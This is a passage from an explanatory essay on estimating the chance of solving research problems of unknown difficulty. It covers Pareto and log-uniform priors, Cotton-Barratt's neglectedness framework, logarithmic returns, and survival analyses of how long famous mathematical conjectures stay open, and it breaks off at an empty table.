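Cutting the prior off at z assumes that people would have recognised a solution if they had reached one. Benkert and Letina give the example of malaria. After Alphonse Laveran found in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, researchers had to find out how the parasite travels between people. If a test found no parasite in soil, it could be that the soil had none or that the test couldn't detect it. If a solution has a one-in-five chance of going unnoticed, then in the six-order example, with q at zero and three orders used up, the chance that somebody has already found it is one in six. The chance that the next doubling contains the threshold falls from 10% to 8.4%. The assumed chance of missing a solution may need to be higher in alignment, where it is hard to tell whether a method has worked.

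The update also treats failure as the only evidence. Caves shows how badly this can go wrong with the example of a prisoner who knows that poison gas will enter the room 30 minutes after a timer starts. When the timer reads 20 minutes, Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of surviving at least ten more, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten remain. Research usually provides less decisive evidence, such as a partial result or a newly discovered obstacle, but this evidence can still outweigh the record of failure. Coefficient Giving deliberately set such evidence aside and used only the inputs to AI research and the absence of AGI up to 2020. Its central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which now looks far too low given how much AI has advanced since.

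A third assumption is that all effort is alike, so only the total matters. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who doesn't know which approaches are sound or whether the problem is easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds at a constant rate, which is higher if the problem is easy, and a flawed approach never succeeds. When an approach fails, the researcher can't tell whether it was flawed or the problem is hard.

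Suppose each approach has an even chance of being sound, and the problem has an even chance of being easy. A sound approach takes 100 researcher-years on average if the problem is easy and 10,000 if it is hard. One field has spent 1,000 researcher-years on a single approach, another has spent 100 on each of ten, and both have failed. The chance that the problem is easy is now 34% in the first field, because its one approach may have been unsound, and 2% in the second. Spending 100 researcher-years on a new approach has an 11% chance of success in the first field and about 1% in the second. The box model would give both fields the same chance, because z is 1,000 in each.

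Wu also finds that the best strategy sometimes involves returning to abandoned approaches. If several new approaches fail too, the problem is probably hard, so an old approach's failure is weaker evidence that the approach was flawed. A researcher who knows the difficulty and follows the best strategy never goes back.

### Fusion and visible distance

Both models give the next unit of effort some chance of success, however small the unit. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that this is wrong for fusion. Another $100 will certainly not produce an economical reactor today, because too much work obviously remains.

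For a rough calculation in a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt assumed a 50% chance that fusion would succeed by the time spending reached 100 times the total so far. If that total is $100 billion, spreading the 50% evenly over the logarithm of spending gives the next $100 about a one-in-nine-billion chance of succeeding, and the next $1 billion about one in 900. If engineers can see that a working plant will take at least another $50 billion, that rules out every difficulty below $150 billion, which has the same effect on the prior as spending the $50 billion and failing.

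| Further spending | Chance of success, ignoring visible distance | Chance of success if at least $50 billion more is needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0% |
| $100 billion (total doubles) | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| $900 billion (total rises tenfold) | 25% | 22% |

If we can see that a problem is still some distance from being solved, a small amount of extra work has no chance of solving it, and the chance that doubling the total work will solve it falls by more than half. The chance for a tenfold increase changes little. The effect is larger when the goal is very far off. Cotton-Barratt's example was sending people to other stars, where the work done so far may not have reached even the low end of the range of plausible difficulties.

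A goal that requires several breakthroughs also starts with little chance of immediate success. When Coefficient Giving modelled AGI as a set of independent goals that researchers had to achieve in full, the yearly chance of success began very low, rose for some decades and then slowly declined. If both models had the same chance of success over the first century, the yearly chance in this model overtook that in the single-goal model after 25 to 50 years.

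Early spending still has value. If fusion research continues at $5 billion a year until it succeeds, an extra $100 now brings the solution forward by about two thirds of a second, even though it has no chance of completing the work itself.

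## Theory: how unknown difficulty yields the rule to favour neglected problems

The chance that one more unit of effort will solve a problem of unknown difficulty is roughly k/z, where z is the effort already spent, and k is α in the Pareto model and 1/ln(y/z) in the box model. If two problems have the same k and one has received a hundredth of the effort, an extra researcher-year is a hundred times as likely to solve the neglected one. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) developed this into a method for deciding which problem to spend on and how much.

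### One funder deciding when to spend

Extra research on a solvable problem mostly changes when the solution arrives, because somebody would probably have found it eventually. Cotton-Barratt therefore imagined a funder who pays for all the research on a problem and has one more dollar. The funder can spend it on research now or invest it for a year first.

Either way, the funder will have paid for the same research by the end of next year, so only the first year matters. Spending now adds k/z to the chance of having the solution this year. If B is the benefit of having the solution for one year, the expected gain is kB/z. Waiting earns i, the real rate of interest. The funder should keep spending while kB/z is greater than i, and stop when cumulative spending reaches

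z = kB/i.

Suppose the interest rate is 3% and k is 1/15, which means a roughly even chance of success within a thousand times the effort so far. Total spending should then be about twice the yearly benefit of a solution. With a two-thirds chance of success within a hundred times the effort so far, the formula gives nearly five times the yearly benefit, though Cotton-Barratt put it at about four.

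If B and k stay the same, a funder who reaches this total without a solution should stop. But B grows with the economy if the discovery would raise national output by a fixed percentage. If B grows at the rate of interest, the best total does too, so the funder should spend i × kB/i = kB each year. With k at 1/15, that is about 7% of the yearly benefit.

The comparison assumes that a funder can freely move research from one year to the next. This is easier with money than with people, since a researcher who takes another job may not come back. The comparison also assumes that a solution keeps providing benefits. Breaking a cipher to read a single message would need a different calculation, because the benefit comes only once.

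### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The factors B, k and 1/z in the expression kB/z match three that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, were already using informally to compare causes. Scale (B) is the good that solving the problem would do. Tractability (k) is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness (1/z) is the percentage increase that one more dollar represents, so it is high when people have spent little. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

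Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce this framework and took the match as some evidence that it is robust. The evidence is weak, because the three factors multiply to the right answer for any returns curve, as Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, explains. Tractability simply absorbs whatever the other two leave out. The more useful result is a formula for tractability, which had been the hardest factor to put a number on:

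k = θp / ln(y/z).

Here p is the chance of success by the time effort reaches y, and θ is a correction for anything the box model gets wrong. p is close to zero if a solution is impossible, as with a perpetual motion machine, and θ is close to zero if a solution is clearly a long way off, as with sending people to other stars. Otherwise, most of the uncertainty is in ln(y/z), which varies little. Raising y from ten times z to a billion times z makes the problem look vastly harder but lowers k only by a factor of nine.

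Neglectedness varies much more. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and on tackling factory farming at under $100 million, a ratio of more than 3,000. The framework scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. Factory farming therefore scores about seven points higher than global health on neglectedness, while changing y from ten times z to a billion times z would lower a problem's tractability score by less than two points. This difference is the main argument for paying so much attention to neglectedness. A funder can often find out roughly how much others have spent, and a large error about the remaining difficulty changes the estimate little.

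Estimating the factors separately can still mislead when they depend on each other. In an example from Moorhouse, a box contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. An hour's work is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes with the almost impossible puzzle. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success of about one half wrongly gives $250. A funder who estimates B and k separately makes the same mistake if the most valuable version of a problem is also the hardest.

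### When other people are also paying

Most donors give to problems that other funders also support. Suppose the others will spend R dollars on the problem this year and R(n) dollars in a later year n, whatever the donor does. If they would have solved it in year n, the donor's extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) of a year, which is worth B/R(n). The expected value of the dollar is the sum of these amounts over all future years, each multiplied by the chance that the solution comes in that year.

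Cotton-Barratt calculated those chances by assuming that funding grows exponentially, so cumulative spending rises by the same ratio every year. Since a log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios, the problem is equally likely to be solved in each year, as judged today. For example, if funding grows at 7% a year and y is a thousand times z, cumulative spending will take about a century to reach y, and each year has about a 1% chance. If funding stopped growing, the yearly chance would fall to about 0.2% after 50 years.

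Adding up the years gives an expected value per dollar of roughly

Bp / (R ln(y/z)).

The growth rate cancels out because faster growth raises each year's chance of success but also reduces the speed-up that the donor's dollar buys in later years.

For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times its current level. The formula gives about $22 of benefit to society for each extra dollar spent. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the world may be spending much too little on fusion, and that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile. The estimate depends much more on some of the guesses than on others.

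| Change to the fusion estimate | Benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $22 |
| At least $50 billion more needed, with $100 billion spent so far | $15 |
| 50% chance within 10,000 times the effort so far, instead of 100 times | $11 |
| World spends $20 billion a year, not $5 billion | $5 |
| 10% chance within 100 times the effort so far, instead of 50% | $4 |
| Solution worth $100 billion a year, not $1,000 billion | $2 |

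Making the problem a hundred times harder only halves the return, while a tenfold error in the benefit changes the return tenfold. The benefit is also hard to estimate because it depends on how cheap fusion power would be and what it would replace.

A second, smaller benefit is that once someone solves the problem, the others can spend the last of their research money on something else. With funding growing at 5% a year, interest at 3%, and the freed money worth 80% as much to the donor as the donor's own money, this adds only about 14 cents per dollar in the fusion example. This benefit matters more when a solution is likely to come soon.

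The assumption that other funders won't react is more doubtful. A donation might persuade them that the field is worth supporting, or that it now needs less of their money. If they quickly withdrew 50 cents for every dollar donated, the return would halve. The formula also needs changing for a problem with a deadline, because it measures the value of getting a solution sooner.

Dalton, who worked with Cotton-Barratt as a research intern, applied these methods to medical research on diseases of the developing world. The estimate for the whole sector was 13.9 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per $1,000, or about $72 per year of healthy life. For some diseases, the estimate was almost ten times better. Dalton warned that the figures were very uncertain. The calculation also left out two considerations that would have raised the estimates.

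People can easily overestimate how often an extra contribution will be decisive. Moorhouse considers a donor who knows how much effort everyone else will make in total and values only a complete solution. Suppose others will put in 900 researcher-years, the donor can add 200, and the best guess at the difficulty is 1,000. If that guess were exactly right, the donor would be certain to make the difference. If the difficulty is instead log-uniform between 10 and 100,000, the chance is only about 2%. Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make people too pessimistic. If the best guess were 2,000 researcher-years, the donor's work would look useless, but a log-uniform prior between 20 and 200,000 would still give it about a 2% chance of being decisive.

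### From one problem to a whole field

For a single problem, the expected benefit rises smoothly with effort, but the actual benefit is zero until effort reaches D. A research field contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argued in another essay that its actual returns should also be roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources yields roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt called this the law of logarithmic returns, a name the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already used in a 1978 book and in *The law of logarithmic returns and its implications* (1997). Rescher argued in the 1978 book that science had made steady progress while its resources grew exponentially, and that progress would slow if the resources stopped growing.

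Cotton-Barratt's version assumes that a field's problems are separate and unlike one another, and that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. It also assumes that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, because such a discovery would make the field's returns jump.

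Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about ten, and ten that take about a hundred. The first group takes 10 researcher-years in total, the second 100 and the third 1,000. If all three groups are equally valuable, each tenfold increase in effort brings the same benefit.

This example assumes that researchers start with the easiest problems, which makes sense if they know how hard each problem is but not how valuable it is. If they knew both, they would start with the problems that had the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. The result would be similar, because difficulty varies much more than benefit and so largely determines the ratio. If they knew neither, they might work on every problem at once with equal effort. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expected their results to fall between these extremes.

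To see how much the order matters, Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The first has a difficulty of 1 and each later one is 5% harder than the one before, so the last has a difficulty of 125. Solving all of them takes about 2,610 units of effort. (Cotton-Barratt's total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem.) If researchers work on all the problems at once, they have solved 16 after 200 units, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. The table shows how the benefit of one more unit of effort falls as the total increases. The easiest-first column is calculated from the same list of difficulties.

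| Increase in effort | Exactly logarithmic | Easiest first | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems, 200 to 1,000 units | 5 times | 4.6 times | about 4 times |
| 100 problems, 1,000 to 2,000 units | 2 times | 2.0 times | about 1.4 times |
| 200 problems, 1,000 to 2,000 units | 2 times | 2.0 times | about 1.9 times |

Returns fall more slowly than the law predicts when researchers work on everything at once, especially near the end of the list, because each solved problem frees effort for those that remain. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this is mostly an artefact. A field usually gains new questions as it grows, though the classification of finite simple groups may be an exception. But new questions also make the law's assumption of a fixed list unrealistic. A discovery that opens up many easy problems could make the next doubling of effort more productive than the last.

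Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, supported the theory with data on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Drug approvals fit quite well for several decades. According to Scannell, writing for the OECD, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. That is a halving every nine years, as logarithmic returns predict if cumulative spending doubled over the same interval. Approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose a little, but each of the newer drugs suited fewer patients, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of benefit. Stricter regulation, or competition from good older drugs, could also have caused much of the decline.

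Experience curves are weaker evidence. The cost of making a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number produced doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a $100 product falls to $80, then $64, then about $51. Each doubling saves less money than the one before, so the returns are logarithmic if progress is measured as a percentage fall in cost, but not if it is measured in dollars saved. Quality of life is less closely related to the theory, because it depends on much more than research. These examples make logarithmic returns a reasonable first guess for a field, but they don't show that a wide spread of difficulties is the cause.

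### How much tractability can vary

80,000 Hours' scoring allows scale to vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and tractability by four. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argued that four is too many for tractability. Kwa's baseline was a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by the next doubling of resources. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and people rarely find such an easy problem that is also important and neglected. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance. Kwa thought most problems with a solution are easier than that, including a Mars colony and the Riemann hypothesis.

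The upper limit follows from arithmetic, since no doubling can solve more than all of a problem. The lower limit is a judgement. In the box model, a 10% chance per doubling corresponds to a highest difficulty of a thousand times the effort so far. To get 1% per doubling from a wider range alone, the highest difficulty would have to be about 10³⁰ times the effort so far, which is absurd for any human project. In practice, a chance as low as 1% must come from doubt that a solution exists, or from evidence that it is still far away. Kwa's range is therefore reasonable for problems that are probably solvable and might be easy, but it is of little use for other problems.

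Kwa and one reader of the essay disagreed about how likely a student is to solve a mathematics problem after spending 100 hours on it without success. Kwa thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably more than 1%, because the student might find a trick. The reader thought it could easily be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones. Kwa accepted that the answer depends partly on whether the student can learn new material, and wasn't sure which case is more like real research.

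The range can also give absurd results when people are free to decide what counts as one problem. *ITN 201* (Vaintrob, 2025), a guide to mistakes in using the three factors, describes a programme to vaccinate 100 people. Suppose someone redefines its goal to include another 100,000 unreachable people in a war zone. The scale rises a thousandfold and the problem looks just as neglected. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the programme now appears ten times as good, although it would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

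A similar mistake is to use a broad definition of the problem for scale and a narrow one for neglectedness. For example, better decisions in governments and companies would have enormous benefits. Few people describe their job as "improving institutional decision-making", but many others, such as auditors and civil service reformers, work towards the same end. If the narrow count includes only 1% of the relevant work, the estimated value of an extra dollar is a hundred times too high. Vaintrob trusts the method most for narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes.

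### When neglect is a warning

People sometimes neglect a problem because they have looked at it and seen no way to make progress. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that scientists at Bell Labs did not work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no "attack" on them. Low spending on teleportation makes it highly neglected, but it is also a sign that a physicist's time would be better spent elsewhere.

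Suppose one problem has received a hundredth as much effort as another. If they are equally tractable, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good on the neglected one. If the neglect lowers our estimate of the chance that it is solvable from 100% to 10%, the advantage falls to a factor of ten. It disappears only if the chance falls to 1%. So a problem can be worth funding even if its neglect is a bad sign, unless competent people have looked closely and given up. Their brief, unfunded attempts may not appear in the spending figures, in which case z is also too low.

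There may also be nobody to fund. A reader of Kwa's essay who had investigated ways of adapting to extreme heat could not find any organisations working on them. A donor could pay to start one, but the first dollars would buy very little. Another reader, responding to *A cause can be too neglected*, suggested that tractability should already account for such problems. By definition it should, but a funder who has to investigate tractability separately for every neglected problem loses the shortcut that made the rule attractive.

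Some tasks have a known minimum cost, as in Cotton-Barratt's example of the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on it when the pandemic began, so the first million dollars was a huge proportional increase. But going from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for vaccinating billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. A log-uniform prior between $1 million and $1 trillion would have given both doublings the same 5% chance of success. Early money can be valuable if it attracts more, but here much larger sums were obviously coming anyway.

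### Returns that are not logarithmic

If returns are linear, earlier spending doesn't change the value of the next dollar, so a project's neglectedness should not count in its favour. Kwa gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each load costs about the same. Moorhouse makes a similar point about giving cash to people in extreme poverty. While very many people are still poor, the next 1% of progress is worth about as much as the last.

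Neglect counts against a project that has a known cost and is useful only when finished. Suppose two equally useful railways each cost $10 billion, and builders have already spent $9 billion on one and $1 billion on the other. Another $1 billion would complete the first but leave the second useless. A rule based only on past spending would make the second railway nine times as attractive. *Against neglectedness* criticises 80,000 Hours' framework on similar grounds, and adds that the framework ignores how steeply returns diminish. Research problems of unknown difficulty are also worth most when solved, but past spending on them doesn't show how close they are to a solution.

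Returns can also diminish faster or more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies. Suppose the opportunities in a field follow a Pareto distribution, so that the amount of money the field can absorb at a cost-effectiveness of c or better is proportional to c^(−β). If funders take the best opportunities first, then after they have spent a total of E, the value of the next dollar is proportional to E^(−1/β). Returns are logarithmic when β is 1. If all the problems in a field are equally valuable and their difficulties are log-uniform, the cost of solving every problem up to a given difficulty is roughly proportional to that difficulty, so β is 1.

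| β | Fall in the value of the next dollar when spending doubles | Advantage of a field with a hundredth of the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 10,000 times |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | 50% | 100 times |
| 2 | 29% | 10 times |
| 2.67 | 23% | about 6 times |

The last row uses the exponent that Coefficient Giving adopted in 2021 for the charities GiveWell recommends, although Coefficient Giving treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Cotton-Barratt still favoured the logarithmic curve for the difficulty of important breakthroughs, but thought a Pareto distribution might suit opportunities to fund research, because a funder can always find plenty of mediocre projects. If it does, a donor choosing between two research fields should give neglect less weight than kB/z implies.

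## Dated lists: how long famous conjectures stayed open

Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate α, the exponent in the Pareto model, from problems that people had already solved. Mathematics is well suited to this because a conjecture is normally either open or settled, as the threshold model assumes, and the dates when it was stated and settled are usually available. Several researchers have compiled lists of these dates, mostly from Wikipedia. The lists record years rather than effort, so estimating α from them requires further assumptions about how quickly effort grew.

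### P versus NP and 18 solved problems

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Steve Cook stated it precisely in 1971. In December 2010, *New Scientist* published a forecast by Arbesman and Courtland, who gave it roughly a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. According to *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), Arbesman and Courtland took 18 solved problems and calculated what share had been solved within any given number of years. Since 2024 is 53 years after Cook's statement, about half of the 18 were presumably solved within 53 years.

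One reader objected that the sample contained only solved problems. Leaving out open problems can make the average wait look much too short. Suppose every open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, so the average wait is 100 years, and mathematicians pose 2% more conjectures each year than the year before. Most conjectures are then young, and the solved ones mostly took little time, so their average wait is only 33 years.

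Another reader, Bolton, objected that waiting times from earlier centuries might not apply to a modern problem, because there were now more mathematicians and they had better methods.

### A constant chance of 1% a year

Hisano and Sornette studied the question with a longer list that included open problems. They started from Wikipedia's list of conjectures and looked up when each one was stated and when, if ever, it was proved or disproved. They could date 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

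The number of new conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. This limits what we can learn from any such list. If growth had always been at that rate, only about 14% of conjectures would be more than a century old, so few would have had the chance to stay open that long. However long conjectures really take to solve, the number solved after a given wait should fall by at least 2% for each extra year of waiting.

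The ages of the open conjectures did not fit this limit, because there were too few young conjectures for the number of old ones. Hisano and Sornette inferred that the list was missing many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades. They then dropped every case shorter than 20 years, which left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. Both groups then fit the 2% limit closely, except for the four longest waits.

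To find what kind of process could produce these data, they simulated lists of conjectures, drawing each waiting time from one of four distributions. An exponential distribution with a constant hazard of 1% a year fitted best. A simple calculation gives almost the same figure. If new conjectures grow at a steady rate a and each has a yearly hazard h, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at h/a. With 42 solved, 80 open and growth of 2% a year, h is 1.05%.

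But the other three distributions, including a lognormal, fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette chose the exponential because it was the simplest, and said only that they could not reject it. Their data are therefore also compatible with a hazard that changes as a conjecture ages, which a wide spread of difficulties might produce.

Their own limit also gives some reason to doubt the constant hazard. If the hazard were constant, the number of solved conjectures should fall by about 3% for each extra year of waiting, because the 1% hazard adds to the 2% growth. A fall of only 2% looks more like a heavy tail, in which very long waits are common. But a shortage of shorter waits on the list would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

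### What the forecast for P versus NP should have been

Hisano and Sornette used the 1% hazard to estimate a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. They wrote that the calculation also took account of the growing number of mathematicians, but 41% is simply

1 − e^(−0.53),

the chance that an event with a constant hazard of 1% a year happens within 53 years. If the hazard had started at 1% in 1971 and grown by 2% a year along with the number of mathematicians, the chance would have been 61%.

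A larger problem is that 41% is the chance someone would have given in 1971. By 2012, the question had been open for 41 years. Past failure makes no difference under a constant hazard, so the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This figure also doesn't depend on the starting date. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, considers counting from 1956, when Kurt Gödel described the problem in a letter to John von Neumann. That would raise the 41% to 49%.

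P versus NP was still open on 4 December 2026, when the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) reported no solution. The institute offers a million dollars for one. In November, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Researchers had considered it a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proof doesn't settle P versus NP, because an ordinary computer has many more ways to find a shortcut (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026).

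One failed forecast is only weak evidence against the method behind it. If someone had found the 50% and 11% forecasts equally credible, then after 2024 passed without a solution, they should still give the 50% forecast about a 36% chance of being the better of the two.

### A survival curve for conjectures

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, handled open conjectures in a more standard way. Its researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia with their dates in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports the result as a Kaplan–Meier estimate. This method is common in medicine, and *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026), for example, applies it to cancer patients. A medical study usually ends while some patients are still alive,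 so researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. Statisticians call such cases censored. Open conjectures are also censored, because we know only how long they have stayed open so far.

For each age at which conjectures were resolved, the method divides the number resolved at that age, d, by the number still open and under observation just before it, n. The estimated share still open at age t is the product of (1 − d/n) over all such ages up to t.

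Suppose three of five conjectures were settled after 10, 50 and 200 years, and the other two are still open at ages 30 and 80. At age 10, one of the five is settled, so the share still open drops to 80%. At age 30, one conjecture leaves the calculation because nobody knows its later history. At age 50, one of the remaining three is settled, and the share drops to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. Counting only the settled conjectures would give 33%.

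An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the AI Impacts data closely. On that curve, half of the conjectures open at any time are still open 117 years later, and an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year. Hisano and Sornette's figure of 1% corresponds to a half-life of 69 years.

The later part of the curve depends on very few conjectures, and Bergal warns that there is little data for its last hundred years. The curve reaches zero at 750 years. A Kaplan–Meier estimate does this only when the last conjecture under observation is resolved. AI Impacts left this point out of the fit because its spreadsheet could not fit an exponential to a value of zero.

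### Which conjectures get onto a list

A Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for conjectures that are still open, but not for those missing from the list. Bergal's half-life applies only to conjectures that people remember as notable, often because many attempts to settle them failed. A question answered within days will probably appear as a lemma in a paper and never get its own Wikipedia page.

For example, suppose half of all conjectures have a 10% chance of being resolved each year and the other half have a 0.5% chance. If only conjectures that stay open for 20 years become famous, the easy half makes up just 13% of the famous ones. A survival curve that starts at the date of each conjecture would add to this bias, because it would count the first 20 years as a period when every conjecture could have been resolved and none was. It would be fairer to start the curve when each conjecture became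 famous, but that date is much harder to find.

Hisano and Sornette's figures show signs of this bias. Their 20-year cut removed 18 solved conjectures and four open ones. Of the 140 conjectures that were either solved within 20 years or stayed open at least that long, about 13% were solved within 20 years. A constant hazard of 1% a year would give 18%.

Some biases would instead make conjectures appear to be solved faster than they are. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and that very recent solutions may also be easier to remember. Nobody has measured these effects, but the omission of quickly solved problems seems likely to be the largest, since most questions mathematicians ask never become famous. The true hazard for an ordinary research question is therefore probably well above 1% a year. The omission matters less to a funder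 interested in problems that are already famous, because those problems went through the same selection.

### From years to effort

If a conjecture's difficulty is unknown, the chance that a given amount of work will solve it should fall as failures accumulate. The yearly chance of solving it can still stay constant, because the number of mathematicians has grown and more work is done each year. If the yearly chance stays at 1% while effort grows by 2% a year, the chance per researcher-year falls by 86% over a century.

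This gives a way to estimate α. Let h be the yearly hazard and g the yearly growth rate of cumulative effort. After t more years, the chance that a conjecture is still open is e^(−ht), and cumulative effort has grown from z to ze^(gt). In terms of effort, the chance that the conjecture survives until the total reaches Z is therefore

(z/Z)^(h/g).

This is the Pareto distribution with α = h/g. If h is 1% and g is 2%, α is 0.5, and the next doubling of effort has a 29% chance of success. The AI Impacts half-life gives an α of about 0.3, which makes the chance 19%.

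These values are derived from several assumptions, and nobody has measured them directly. The most important assumption is how fast the number of mathematicians grew. Hisano and Sornette used world population as a stand-in, which they thought probably understated the growth. Faster growth means more work went into each year without a solution, which lowers α.

| Yearly growth in cumulative effort | Time for effort to double | Hazard of 1% a year: α and chance per doubling | Half-life of 117 years: α and chance per doubling |
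|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1.0, 50% | 0.59, 34% |
| 2% | 35 years | 0.50, 29% | 0.30, 19% |
| 4% | 17 years | 0.25, 16% | 0.15, 10% |
| 7% | 10 years | 0.14, 9% | 0.08, 6% |

The calculation also assumes that cumulative effort grows at the same rate throughout a conjecture's life. This is reasonable if earlier mathematics counts as work towards the conjecture. If only work done after the conjecture was posed counts, the total starts at zero and doubles very quickly at first. With a 1% yearly hazard and yearly effort growing at 2%, the chance of a solution per doubling would then be 8% for a conjecture ten years old, 22% at fifty years and 27% at a hundred, slowly approaching 29%.

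Effort on a particular conjecture also doesn't always follow the size of the profession, and a list of dates can't show how that effort changed. Many mathematicians may take up a problem after a breakthrough and abandon it when they run out of ideas, as most had with the Riemann hypothesis by early 2026.

Even so, the popular rule that each doubling of effort has an even chance of success looks too optimistic for famous conjectures. If effort doubles every 35 years, the rule gives a half-life of 35 years, about half Hisano and Sornette's figure and less than a third of the AI Impacts figure. The rule would match the 1% hazard only if cumulative effort grew by 1% a year.

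Lipton found a related conflict when applying the even-odds rule to years instead of effort. The rule gives a conjecture that has been open for 87 years a 75% chance of lasting at least another 29. Hisano and Sornette's constant hazard of 1% a year gives almost the same answer, but the two diverge for older conjectures, because under the rule, the longer a conjecture has been open, the longer it is likely to stay open. Lipton concluded that something must be wrong with at least one of the approaches, and noted that only Hisano and Sornette's had data behind it. Growth in effort may explain part of the conflict, since an old conjecture has survived more attempts but also faces more mathematicians each year.

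Here too, the rule works poorly for young problems. Ken Regan, who wrote the post with Lipton, learned of P versus NP in 1979, eight years after Cook stated it. If Regan had treated 1979 as a random moment in the time the problem would stay open, the rule would have given a 75% chance of a solution by 2003.

### Whether the curve fits a box

The lists can also be compared with the box model. If effort grows by a constant percentage each year, a log-uniform prior implies that a conjecture, judged at the outset, is equally likely to be solved in any year, so the share still open falls in a straight line. A Pareto distribution gives an exponential curve. The table compares the AI Impacts curve with a straight line that has the same halfway point.

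| Years since someone posed the conjecture | Still open, half-life of 117 years | Still open, box model with the same halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 79% |
| 100 | 55% | 57% |
| 150 | 41% | 36% |
| 200 | 31% | 15% |
| 234 | 25% | 0% |

The close exponential fit that Bergal reports therefore favours the Pareto model, but only weakly. The two columns are similar for the first 150 years and diverge later, where there are fewer conjectures and the box model is least trustworthy because of its hard upper limit.

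The lists are even less useful for estimating how wide a range of difficulty the prior should cover. If effort grows by 2% a year, the 234 years in the table cover a factor of about 100 in effort. If it grows by 6%, they cover a factor of about a million. The same dates are therefore consistent with difficulties that span two orders of magnitude or six, and we would need a separate record of effort to tell which is right.

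### Laplace's rule and a test set in advance

All of these estimates are retrospective and use conjectures that somebody had already chosen to remember. In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a forward-looking test by listing 206 open conjectures with their approximate dates and predicting how many would be resolved.

The predictions use Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at

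(S + 1) / (T + 2).

Sempere treated each year as a trial, so a conjecture that has been open for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of being resolved in the next year. On this model, a 50-year-old conjecture has about a 1.9% chance of being resolved in the next year and a 5.6% chance in the next three.

As in the earthquake example, the answer depends on using a year as the trial. Under Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant version, which is the even-odds rule, a conjecture that has been open for T years has a chance of staying open for another t years of 1/(1 + t/T). The 50-year-old conjecture then has a 5.7% chance of being solved within three years, almost the same as before. The two versions differ much more for a new conjecture. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives it a 50% chance of being solved in its first year and a 95% chance within 20 years, while the time-invariant version gives no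 answer when T is zero.

Sempere took the conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as it stood on 1 November 2022, according to the archived dataset (Sempere, 2022, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*). Sempere left out conjectures without a full page or a substantial section elsewhere, because they were too hard to date or follow, and also left out many conjectures about primes. The table compares the predictions with the average number that each constant hazard rate would give for the same list.

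| Time from November 2022 | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Hazard of 1% a year | Half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|---|
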